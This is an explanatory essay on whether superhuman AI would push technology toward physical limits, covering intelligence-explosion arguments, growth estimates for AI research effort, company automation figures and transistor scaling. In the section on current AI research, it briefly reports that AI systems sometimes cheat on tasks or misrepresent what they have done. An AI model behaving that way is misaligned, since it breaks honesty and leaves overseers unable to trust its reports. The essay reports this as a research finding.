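# Whether superhuman AI would drive technology toward physical limits, and how fast

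## The argument and what it needs to be true

Some researchers expect superhuman AI to push technology close to physical limits within years or decades. Superhuman AI means an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including research. Such systems could take over inventing and improving things, and do far more of it than people do now. Computers, materials and machines would keep getting smaller, faster or more energy-efficient until little further improvement was physically possible.

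The claim holds only if four premises are true:

1. AI can do research. It can find new results and designs as well as repeat known ones.
2. AI can supply far more research effort than people can, because computers can run many copies of a system and run each copy fast.
3. Present technology is far below what physics allows.
4. No bottleneck holds the pace near today's. A bottleneck is an input that holds back the whole process however much the other inputs grow: an experiment that takes a year, say, or a factory that nobody has permission to build.

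The claim needs all of these premises, but they bear on two different questions. How far technology could go depends mainly on the headroom that physics leaves. Human researchers without any AI might use up that headroom too, given enough centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed something close to this, which the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* words as the hypothesis that all the capabilities physics allows will eventually arrive, provided that scientific and technological work does not cease. How soon technology could get there, which the conjecture leaves open, depends on the other three premises: whether AI can do the research, how much of it AI can do, and what the research has to wait for.

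How far technology goes and when it gets there are not entirely separate questions. If some designs are beyond any human mind, AI's research ability affects both. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within the grasp of human-level thought, but adds that this is weak evidence that greater minds would find nothing more. A permanent bottleneck, such as a ban that is never lifted, would also determine how far technology goes as well as when.

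Distances from current technology to a physical limit are so large that writers on the subject measure them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. The unit doesn't show how hard each factor of ten is to achieve, and the sixth may be far harder than the first.

It also matters which limit someone is measuring to. A physical limit is a bound set by the laws of physics that no design can pass. An engineering limit is the bound of one kind of technology, such as silicon transistors, and another kind might pass it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has an estimate that shows the gap. Chip technology might improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm, and by about six if it approached the Landauer limit, the least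 heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. Refining today's chips would therefore use up a factor of a hundred out of a possible million. The rest would need replacements that nobody has yet built. (Even the Landauer limit binds only computers that erase information, so it is not the last word on computing.)

Bostrom calls the endpoint of technological development "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. Physics may permit an object that no feasible process can assemble, in which case even a mature technology would never reach the physical limit.

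### Where the argument comes from

The argument usually starts from a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His paragraph covers the research premises but not the other two, which concern how much room physics leaves for better technology and what the machines might have to wait for.

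In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the idea from machine design to progress in general. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued by analogy with evolution. People can test possibilities in their heads rather than in the world, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would outpace people by a similar margin. Developments that his contemporaries expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably come in the twenty-first century.

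Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, and that date has passed. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. A missed date is evidence about how well a forecaster judges timing, but it has no bearing on where the physical limits lie.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument as explicit premises. He thinks the premise most open to attack is the "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could fail if returns diminish. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the gains would compound to only about 21%. Chalmers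 also adds the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness and deliberate prevention, which are the human part of the bottleneck premise.

Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out unlimited growth. He still thinks the arguments give some reason to expect speed and intelligence to reach the limits of what is physically possible, and he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits. This is an early form of the modern claim, though it concerns minds rather than technology at large. According to the philosopher Thorstad, a nontrivial minority of contemporary AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis.

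### A four-year sum

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is smarter, from a "speed explosion", in which each generation is only faster. He quotes a version of the speed explosion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, published in 1996.

Yudkowsky's starting assumption is that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Suppose that AI systems as capable as people take over the designing, and that they run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. The total time is

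T = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is the original sum without its first term. So T − 2 = T/2, and T = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed is infinite at the end of them.

The speed becomes infinite because the dots at the end of the sum stand for endless doublings, which any physical limit on speed would rule out. If chips could become at most a million times faster, the series would stop after about twenty doublings. Those twenty would still take almost the full four years, about two minutes less.

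The calculation has another gap. The twentieth doubling would take about two minutes, and in that time someone would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move the AI onto it. Yudkowsky's series counts all the time between chip generations as thinking time. If each generation also needs one year of building and testing, which faster thought does not shorten, the same twenty doublings take twenty-four years. If speed keeps doubling every two years, they take forty. Chips end up a million times faster in all three cases, but the time needed ranges from about four years to forty.

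The series also shows the difference between two kinds of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period. One example is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The estimate is the product of yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, rounded down from 11.25. At a constant tenfold a year, effective compute never becomes infinite.

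Yudkowsky's series grows faster than exponentially, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. After t years the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed: twice at year two, four times at year three, eight times at three and a half. This is hyperbolic growth. With x for the quantity, t for time and g for a constant, the three curves that matter here are:

- exponential: dx/dt = gx
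- hyperbolic: dx/dt = gx²
- S-shaped (in its simplest form): dx/dt = gx(1 − x/L), where L is the limit

In the S-shaped case, the bracket is close to 1 while x is small compared with L, so early growth looks almost exponential. Growth slows as x gets close to L. Hyperbolic growth that meets a limit also flattens, after a steeper climb. Rapid early progress is therefore poor evidence of where the limit is. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow real systems well before growth becomes infinite, but they say it is unknown at what point this would happen to AI-driven AI research.

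The distance to physical limits mainly determines how far technology can go. If progress accelerates, that distance also affects how fast technology advances because, as Forethought points out, a more distant limit gives progress longer to speed up. In Yudkowsky's series, a limit two orders of magnitude above the starting point stops the process after about seven doublings, the last of which takes eleven days. If the limit is six orders of magnitude above the starting point, the last doubling takes two minutes.

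Critics doubt that exponential growth in the inputs produces comparably fast growth in the output. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives computer chess as an example. For more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. The objection is fair, but it depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above another wins about 64% of the time, which is odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A straight line in Elo points is thus exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that intelligence presents the same difficulty, because if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. Claims about devices are less vulnerable to this problem because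 they use fixed physical units such as joules and nanometres. But the chess record doesn't show how much extra research ability it takes to make a device use one joule less.

Yudkowsky gave up the 1996 calculation. In his 2013 paper, he recalls asking at seventeen what happens when computers do the research on computers, but writes that he no longer expects the steady improvement of chips to matter much. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and thinks an AI would sooner spread onto existing hardware than wait for slow factories to make new chips. He also grants that researchers who think fast could end up waiting on clumsy robotic hands and slow experiments, though he suspects a sufficiently capable AI would find quicker ways to act on the world.

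Yudkowsky still holds the conclusion. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that human brains are far from the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near them. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They present this figure as an illustration of what physics permits, and no one has measured it in an AI system. It supports the premises about headroom and research effort but not the bottleneck premise, since a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster also experiences every delay as 10,000 times longer.

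### Three feedback loops

Good's argument has a single loop, in which machines design better machines. Forethought divides it into three, according to what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the software behind AI, including training methods and data. Better software produces better AI, which improves the software again. The clearest case would be a leading AI company whose AI systems do all of its research and engineering. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months.

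In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The same number of factories then produce better chips, and AI running on those chips does more and better design work. The delay in this loop is many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then print enough chips to make a difference.

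In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the raw materials and building and running the factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. A new factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to take over these kinds of work in that order and the loops to add to one another. A software intelligence explosion would need only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion the chip technology loop as well, and a "full-stack" explosion all three. The delays could shrink as technology improves. Once AI had taken over the work, whether any of the loops would accelerate progress depends on how much improvement each extra unit of research produces.

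Only the chip technology loop moves a device toward a physical limit. Better software gets more out of the same chip, and more factories produce more chips of the same kind. The software and production loops would add research effort, which could then go into chips, batteries, drugs or anything else. That transfer is a separate assumption. Chalmers notes that an explosion in one ability raises other abilities only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and he finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

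So far, the evidence for the first premise is strongest in fields where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples of AI work, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, many with machine-checkable proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Closer to physical technology, they mention improvements to production chip circuits and hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, though these hypotheses still need to be tested in the laboratory and in patients. They also caution that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with nanoscale robots.

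## How much research effort AI could supply

AI can add to the world's research effort by running more copies of a system, making each copy think faster, and making each copy think better. Human research grows in the same ways, but slowly, because a new researcher takes more than twenty years to grow up and train, and nobody knows how to make a brain run twice as fast.

Copying is the simplest of these. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a computer can duplicate an AI's memory as well as its program, so every copy starts with the experience of the original. A company could train one system in transistor physics, run a hundred thousand copies of it for a month, and then halt them until it needed them again. Copies of one system can also share what they learn without writing it up. A model learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers, and if many copies average their adjustments,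 each benefits from what the others have done.

Running more copies of an AI is little help with a problem whose steps must be done in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Faster thinking does help, because it shortens every step. Current systems can already read several books in seconds, and more computing power can also speed up their reasoning. But with the same chips, a data centre that runs each copy faster can run fewer copies.

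The effect of better thinking is harder to quantify. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players. If ability matters this much, a modest gain in it could contribute more than a vast number of extra AI copies. Simply counting copies could therefore be misleading, since a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

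Genewein and colleagues also list some disadvantages of digital minds. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form abstract ideas because they can communicate so little of what they think. Machines that exchange data freely might never need such ideas and so might not develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but nobody knows whether it gives them enough.

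### Growth of 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, have estimated how fast AI research effort would grow. They measure this effort by the number of human researchers working remotely who would contribute as much.

Their estimate multiplies two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model of fixed ability. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) from its model GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a smaller model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same amount. They put this 500-fold drop in under three years at roughly tenfold a year. The second trend is the computing power available for running models, which grows about 2.5 times a year. If each copy needs a tenth as much computing power after a year, and 2.5 times as much is available, the number of copies grows 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold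 a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. This figure compares annual percentage growth. AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%. The figure doesn't mean that AI does 600 times as much research, or that technology advances 600 times as fast. The world has about ten million human researchers. If there were also 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, AI would supply a hundredth of the human effort and, at these growth rates, would need about seventeen months to catch up.

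The figure of 600 also depends on how one measures growth. At 25 times a year, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months, while at 4% a year the number of human researchers doubles every 17.7 years. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 82 times faster. The choice of measure also affects their claim that research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If the slowdown cuts annual growth from 2,400% to 24%, the claim holds. If it makes each doubling take 100 times as long, AI effort would double only about every 21 years, more slowly than human effort does now.

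The tenfold fall in running costs is the less secure of the two factors, because it comes from prices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that prices for a given level of performance have fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because companies compete and partly because chips improve. They conservatively put the gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold. Only that gain belongs in the multiplication, since the growth in computing power already includes the better chips. Multiplying it by the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power gives 7.5-fold annual growth in research effort. A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own paper supports a similar figure. According to the footnote, halving the cost of running a model takes about four times as much effective training compute. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, running costs would fall by a factor of about 3.2,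 the square root of ten, and research effort would grow about eightfold.

There are also reasons for a higher estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which they think could raise the estimate from 25 to 75. They also assume that developers use all the progress in training to run more copies, when they could use it to make the copies more capable. They checked the 2.5 against the revenue of major AI companies, which was then growing two- to threefold a year but has since grown faster. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Computing power for running models has probably grown faster as well, unless customers are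 mostly paying more for each unit of it.

| Growth in research effort | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 25 times a year | 2.6 months | about 100 trillion times |
| AI, 8 times a year | 4 months | about 1 billion times |
| AI, 5 times a year | 5.2 months | about 10 million times |
| Human researchers, 4% a year | 17.7 years | about 1.5 times |

The fivefold row is the authors' conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In it, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electrical power, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. The authors expect that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before reaching such limits, probably within a decade.

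The growth rates in the AI rows differ enormously, but all are far higher than the human rate, so the conclusion depends much less on the exact rate than on the assumptions behind all of them. The share of computing power that goes to research has to stay roughly constant, twice as many copies have to contribute twice as much, and, most importantly, AI has to be able to do all of a researcher's cognitive work. If AI can do only nine-tenths of that work, people still have to do the remaining tenth, and their numbers grow by 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades and could do so within a few years.

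### A workforce of millions

The growth rate doesn't show how many AI researchers there would be at the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number from one company's current computing power. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

One calculation starts from an estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If that is treated as a researcher's working day, 10 trillion tokens would match the daily work of 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per day of research could be ten times higher or lower, so the calculation gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands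 that frontier AI companies employ.

The central estimate, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. It might well need more, since developers often improve performance by using larger models or letting them reason for longer. If it needed a hundred times as much, the estimate would fall to 200,000. The calculation also allocates all of OpenAI's tokens to research, leaving none for its customers. Even so, a tenth of the computing power behind the lower figure would run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, more than a frontier company employs now.

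Chan and colleagues add that at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

### How much research AI does now

Today's systems do part of a researcher's job, and the companies that report how much all measure it differently.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, where the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. None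 of the work is at AL5, where the AI would also have to identify the problem and put its solution into use.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. Claude therefore did much of the work and also graded it, so its grades may be too generous. The percentage measures only who does the work, so it could reach 100% without research going any faster if AI took as long over each task as people had.

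OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as an AI that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may produce more in an hour than a person would, or nothing at all.

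OpenAI also reports that, over six months, staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's new code.

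The two statements fit together because writing code is only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much of Anthropic's code that the staff who review it have become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the time taken by the rest of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI cut that to nothing, the project would go only twice as fast.

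Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes this. Ten times a fourfold gain is fortyfold, and the post argues that staff who worked forty times as fast would far more than double the pace. Its guess is that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough. If so, either Anthropic is already close to a doubling or Mythos, one of its models, has not really made employees four times as productive. The post's title suggests that its author doubts the productivity figure.

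That doubt is reasonable, because people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its evidence on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that earlier studies had found answers to such surveys unreliable. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

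There are few independent tests of how well AI can do research, but AI has quickly become better at reproducing known results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were so high that the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing them.

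*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a harder test, which required new research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that by mid-2026 agents were better at writing and running experiments than at producing a study that specialists accept.

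Chan and colleagues also report that an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. They report that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So AI already supplies a large amount of research labour in the companies that build it, but nearly all of that labour still depends on people to set the question and judge the answer.

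### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

The most striking claims of new results are in mathematics. The batch of manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). It contains 722 manuscripts by a model the company had not released, some of which include machine-checkable proofs written in the programming language Lean. The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems. Even when a proof passes Lean's check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is of any interest.

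That is still far less work than checking the whole proof by hand, and quick checking makes an unreliable system more useful. Suppose that one in a thousand of an AI's ideas is right in any field. If each idea is a proof that a computer can check in a minute, one computer will get through a thousand of them in about seventeen hours. If each idea is a battery material that a laboratory needs a month to make and test, one laboratory will need 83 years to get through a thousand.

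Quick checks also help make AI itself better. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding came from letting models generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeeded. A model can make millions of such attempts in training. In biology, the feedback may have to come from real experiments, which are slower and more expensive. Their results are also noisier than those of checking a proof, because a drug can seem to work by chance.

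AI research is on the favourable side of this divide because it happens almost entirely on computers, where an agent can change a program, run it and see whether the score improves. This is one reason Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's intern come from a field that suits AI unusually well, so a semiconductor or battery company that measured its research in the same way might get a much lower figure.

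Software can sometimes replace slow experiments. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and researchers still need experiments for some of the details that determine how a drug acts on a protein. In a field without such measurements, someone would have to make them first.

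## How small devices can get

Physics limits how small a device can get, no matter how much research AI does. How much further a device can shrink is easiest to measure for the transistor, the electrical switch that computer chips contain by the billion, because the chip industry has spent some sixty years making it smaller and publishes its plans for the next fifteen.

Current enters a transistor at the source, passes through a piece of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the drain. The gate sits next to the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulation. A voltage on the gate lets current through the channel, and removing the voltage stops it. A good transistor passes plenty of current when it is on and almost none when it is off.

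As transistors shrink, it gets harder to keep them off. Electrons behave partly as waves, so they sometimes cross a barrier they lack the energy to climb over, an effect called tunnelling. Its probability is roughly proportional to exp(−2κd), where d is the thickness of the barrier and κ depends on the barrier's height and the electron's mass. For a barrier one electronvolt high, κ is about 5 per nanometre (nm). Making that barrier 0.2 nm thinner, about the width of an atom, lets through nearly eight times as many electrons.

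Chipmakers first met this problem in the insulation, which had thinned to about 1.2 nm by the mid-2000s. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium compound that does the same job in a thicker layer, so the old limit was an engineering limit specific to one material. Short channels also leak, which is harder to fix. The magazine Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that gates shorter than about 4 or 5 nm can't work, because random heat motion would flip the transistor on and off. The figure depends on the material. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel researchers have already built silicon transistors with 6 nm gates.

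At this scale a few atoms out of place also matter. In the transistors of the 2010s, the channel was an upright fin with the gate around three sides. Lammers reports an engineer's explanation that fins stopped getting thinner because their width varies by about 0.6 nm, or two to three atoms. If chipmakers aimed for less than about 5.5 nm, some fins would come out below 3.5 nm and might collapse. The newest transistors use stacked horizontal nanosheets, with the gate all the way around each one. Machines grow these sheets in layers, and the sheets' thickness varies by less than 0.2 nm.

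Shrinking the wires between transistors raises their resistance. A wire with half the width and half the height has a quarter of the cross-section, so it has four times the resistance over the same length. Copper also conducts worse in wires narrower than about 40 nm, because electrons start to hit the sides before they would have collided with anything else.

### What the names of chips measure

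Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm", or lately in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre). According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, the number has not matched any physical structure on the chip since the 22 or 28 nm generation.

The real dimensions are pitches, the distances between the centres of neighbouring gates (gate pitch) or neighbouring wires (metal pitch). Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 50 nm and a metal pitch of 32 nm in the lowest layer for Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nm. For TSMC's N2, it gives a memory cell area of about 17,500 square nanometres. A standard cell of this type contains six transistors, so each takes up about 2,900 square nanometres, the area of a square 54 nm on a side. A transistor that really measured 2 nm by 2 nm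 would take up about 1/700 of that area. Both processes are in production, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026).

Intel's gate pitch was already 50 nm in its Intel 4 process, two generations before 18A, and its lowest wires have since moved slightly further apart. The chips still became denser because Intel shrank the standard cell, the ready-made block of transistors that designers use to build circuits. In high-performance designs, the cell's height fell from 240 to 180 nm. Moving the power supply to the back of the chip helped by leaving more room for signal wires on the front.

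The industry expects to continue this way. Imec, a Belgian research centre, publishes a roadmap that chipmakers and their suppliers use for planning. The table shows the May 2026 version, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). The last column is gate pitch multiplied by cell height, a common stand-in for the area a piece of logic needs.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Product |
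|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

The area falls by a factor of 3.2 in twelve years, so density doubles about every seven years. Under Moore's law, which the industry followed for decades, it doubled about every two. The roadmap continues to a generation called A2 around 2041 (alwaysbecurious, 2026, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*). The name means 0.2 nm, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, but the wires will still be many atoms apart.

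Companies' plans are similarly modest. TSMC (2026) says its A13 process, due in 2029, will fit the same circuit into 6% less area than A14, due a year earlier. These dates may be optimistic, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another process, A16, has slipped to 2027.

Forecasts that devices will stop shrinking have a mixed record. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an earlier industry forecast that gate pitch, metal pitch and cell height would stop shrinking around 2024, and that channel length would stay at about 12 nm. Gate and metal pitch have almost stopped shrinking, but cell height has not, and Intel's 6 nm gates show that 12 nm is not a physical limit.

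### Two hundred atoms

Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nm apart, so the 48 nm between two gates spans 200 atoms. If transistors could sit as close together as atoms, a chip could hold 200 times as many along a line, 200² = 40,000 times as many on a surface, and 200³ = 8 million times as many in a solid block. These are increases of 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 orders of magnitude.

Most of this room is unusable, because a transistor needs more than one atom. SemiWiki breaks the gate pitch down into the gate itself, a metal contact that carries the current, and two insulating spacers between them. Intel's experimental transistors have a gate pitch of 45 nm, of which the gate takes up only 6 nm. Shrinking the gate to zero length would shorten the pitch by only 13%. The other 39 nm are harder to reduce, because a narrower contact has more resistance and a thinner spacer insulates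 less well.

If engineers could nevertheless squeeze the gate, contact and spacers into 15 nm, and shrink the transistor equally in the other direction, chips would hold about ten times as many transistors in the same area. That is one of the 4.6 orders of magnitude, and it would probably need a new way of printing. Today's best machines use 13.5 nm light and can print details of about 13 nm. The next type collects light over a wider angle and can print details of 8 nm. A third type, which manufacturers are considering, would reach about 6 nm if resolution keeps improving in proportion.

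In the blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye claims that miniaturisation has already nearly reached its limit. He is about right for the length of a silicon gate, since 6 nm is close to the estimated minimum of 4 or 5 nm. But he is wrong by perhaps a factor of ten for the area of a whole transistor, and he leaves out the third dimension.

Chips have the most room to grow in height. The transistors on a chip form a layer roughly 100 nm thick, on a silicon wafer almost a millimetre thick. Imec expects chipmakers to begin stacking transistors in pairs in the early 2030s. Intel's experiments suggest that this would shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to alwaysbecurious. Flash memory, the kind used in phones, already has about 300 layers of memory cells.

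But stacking saves space without saving many manufacturing steps. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* reports that SK Hynix needed 30% more steps for a recent generation of flash memory with about 35% more layers. Each layer took almost as many steps as before, whereas shrinking transistors used to let a chipmaker produce more of them in roughly the same number of steps. Logic circuits also give off much more heat than flash memory, and heat from a layer in the middle of a stack has to escape through the other layers.

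New channel materials might lower the minimum gate length. Molybdenum disulfide, for example, forms sheets only three atoms thick. A gate can control such a thin channel completely, so the gate can be shorter before current leaks past it. Intel (2023) has shown prototypes made from this family of materials, which it hopes will allow gates well below 10 nm. A team at Tsinghua University used the edge of a single sheet of carbon atoms as a gate 0.34 nm long, though the rest of the transistor was far larger.

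### Building with single atoms

Atomically precise manufacturing means building products with each atom in a chosen place. Chipmakers instead shape material in bulk and accept some variation in where the atoms end up. Chan and colleagues name atomically precise manufacturing as one of the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades.

The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, that as far as he could see, the laws of physics don't forbid arranging atoms one by one. He estimated that, at about a hundred atoms per bit, the text of every book in the world would fit into a cube about 0.13 mm wide, the size of a speck of dust. He suggested reaching that scale by building machine hands that would build smaller hands, which would build still smaller ones. He also warned that small machines would behave differently,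 because gravity would barely affect them and their parts would stick together.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, worked out a detailed version in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). In his scheme, which he called mechanosynthesis, a stiff arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece. The molecule touches nothing else, so it can react only there. The arm then picks up the next molecule. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to meet.

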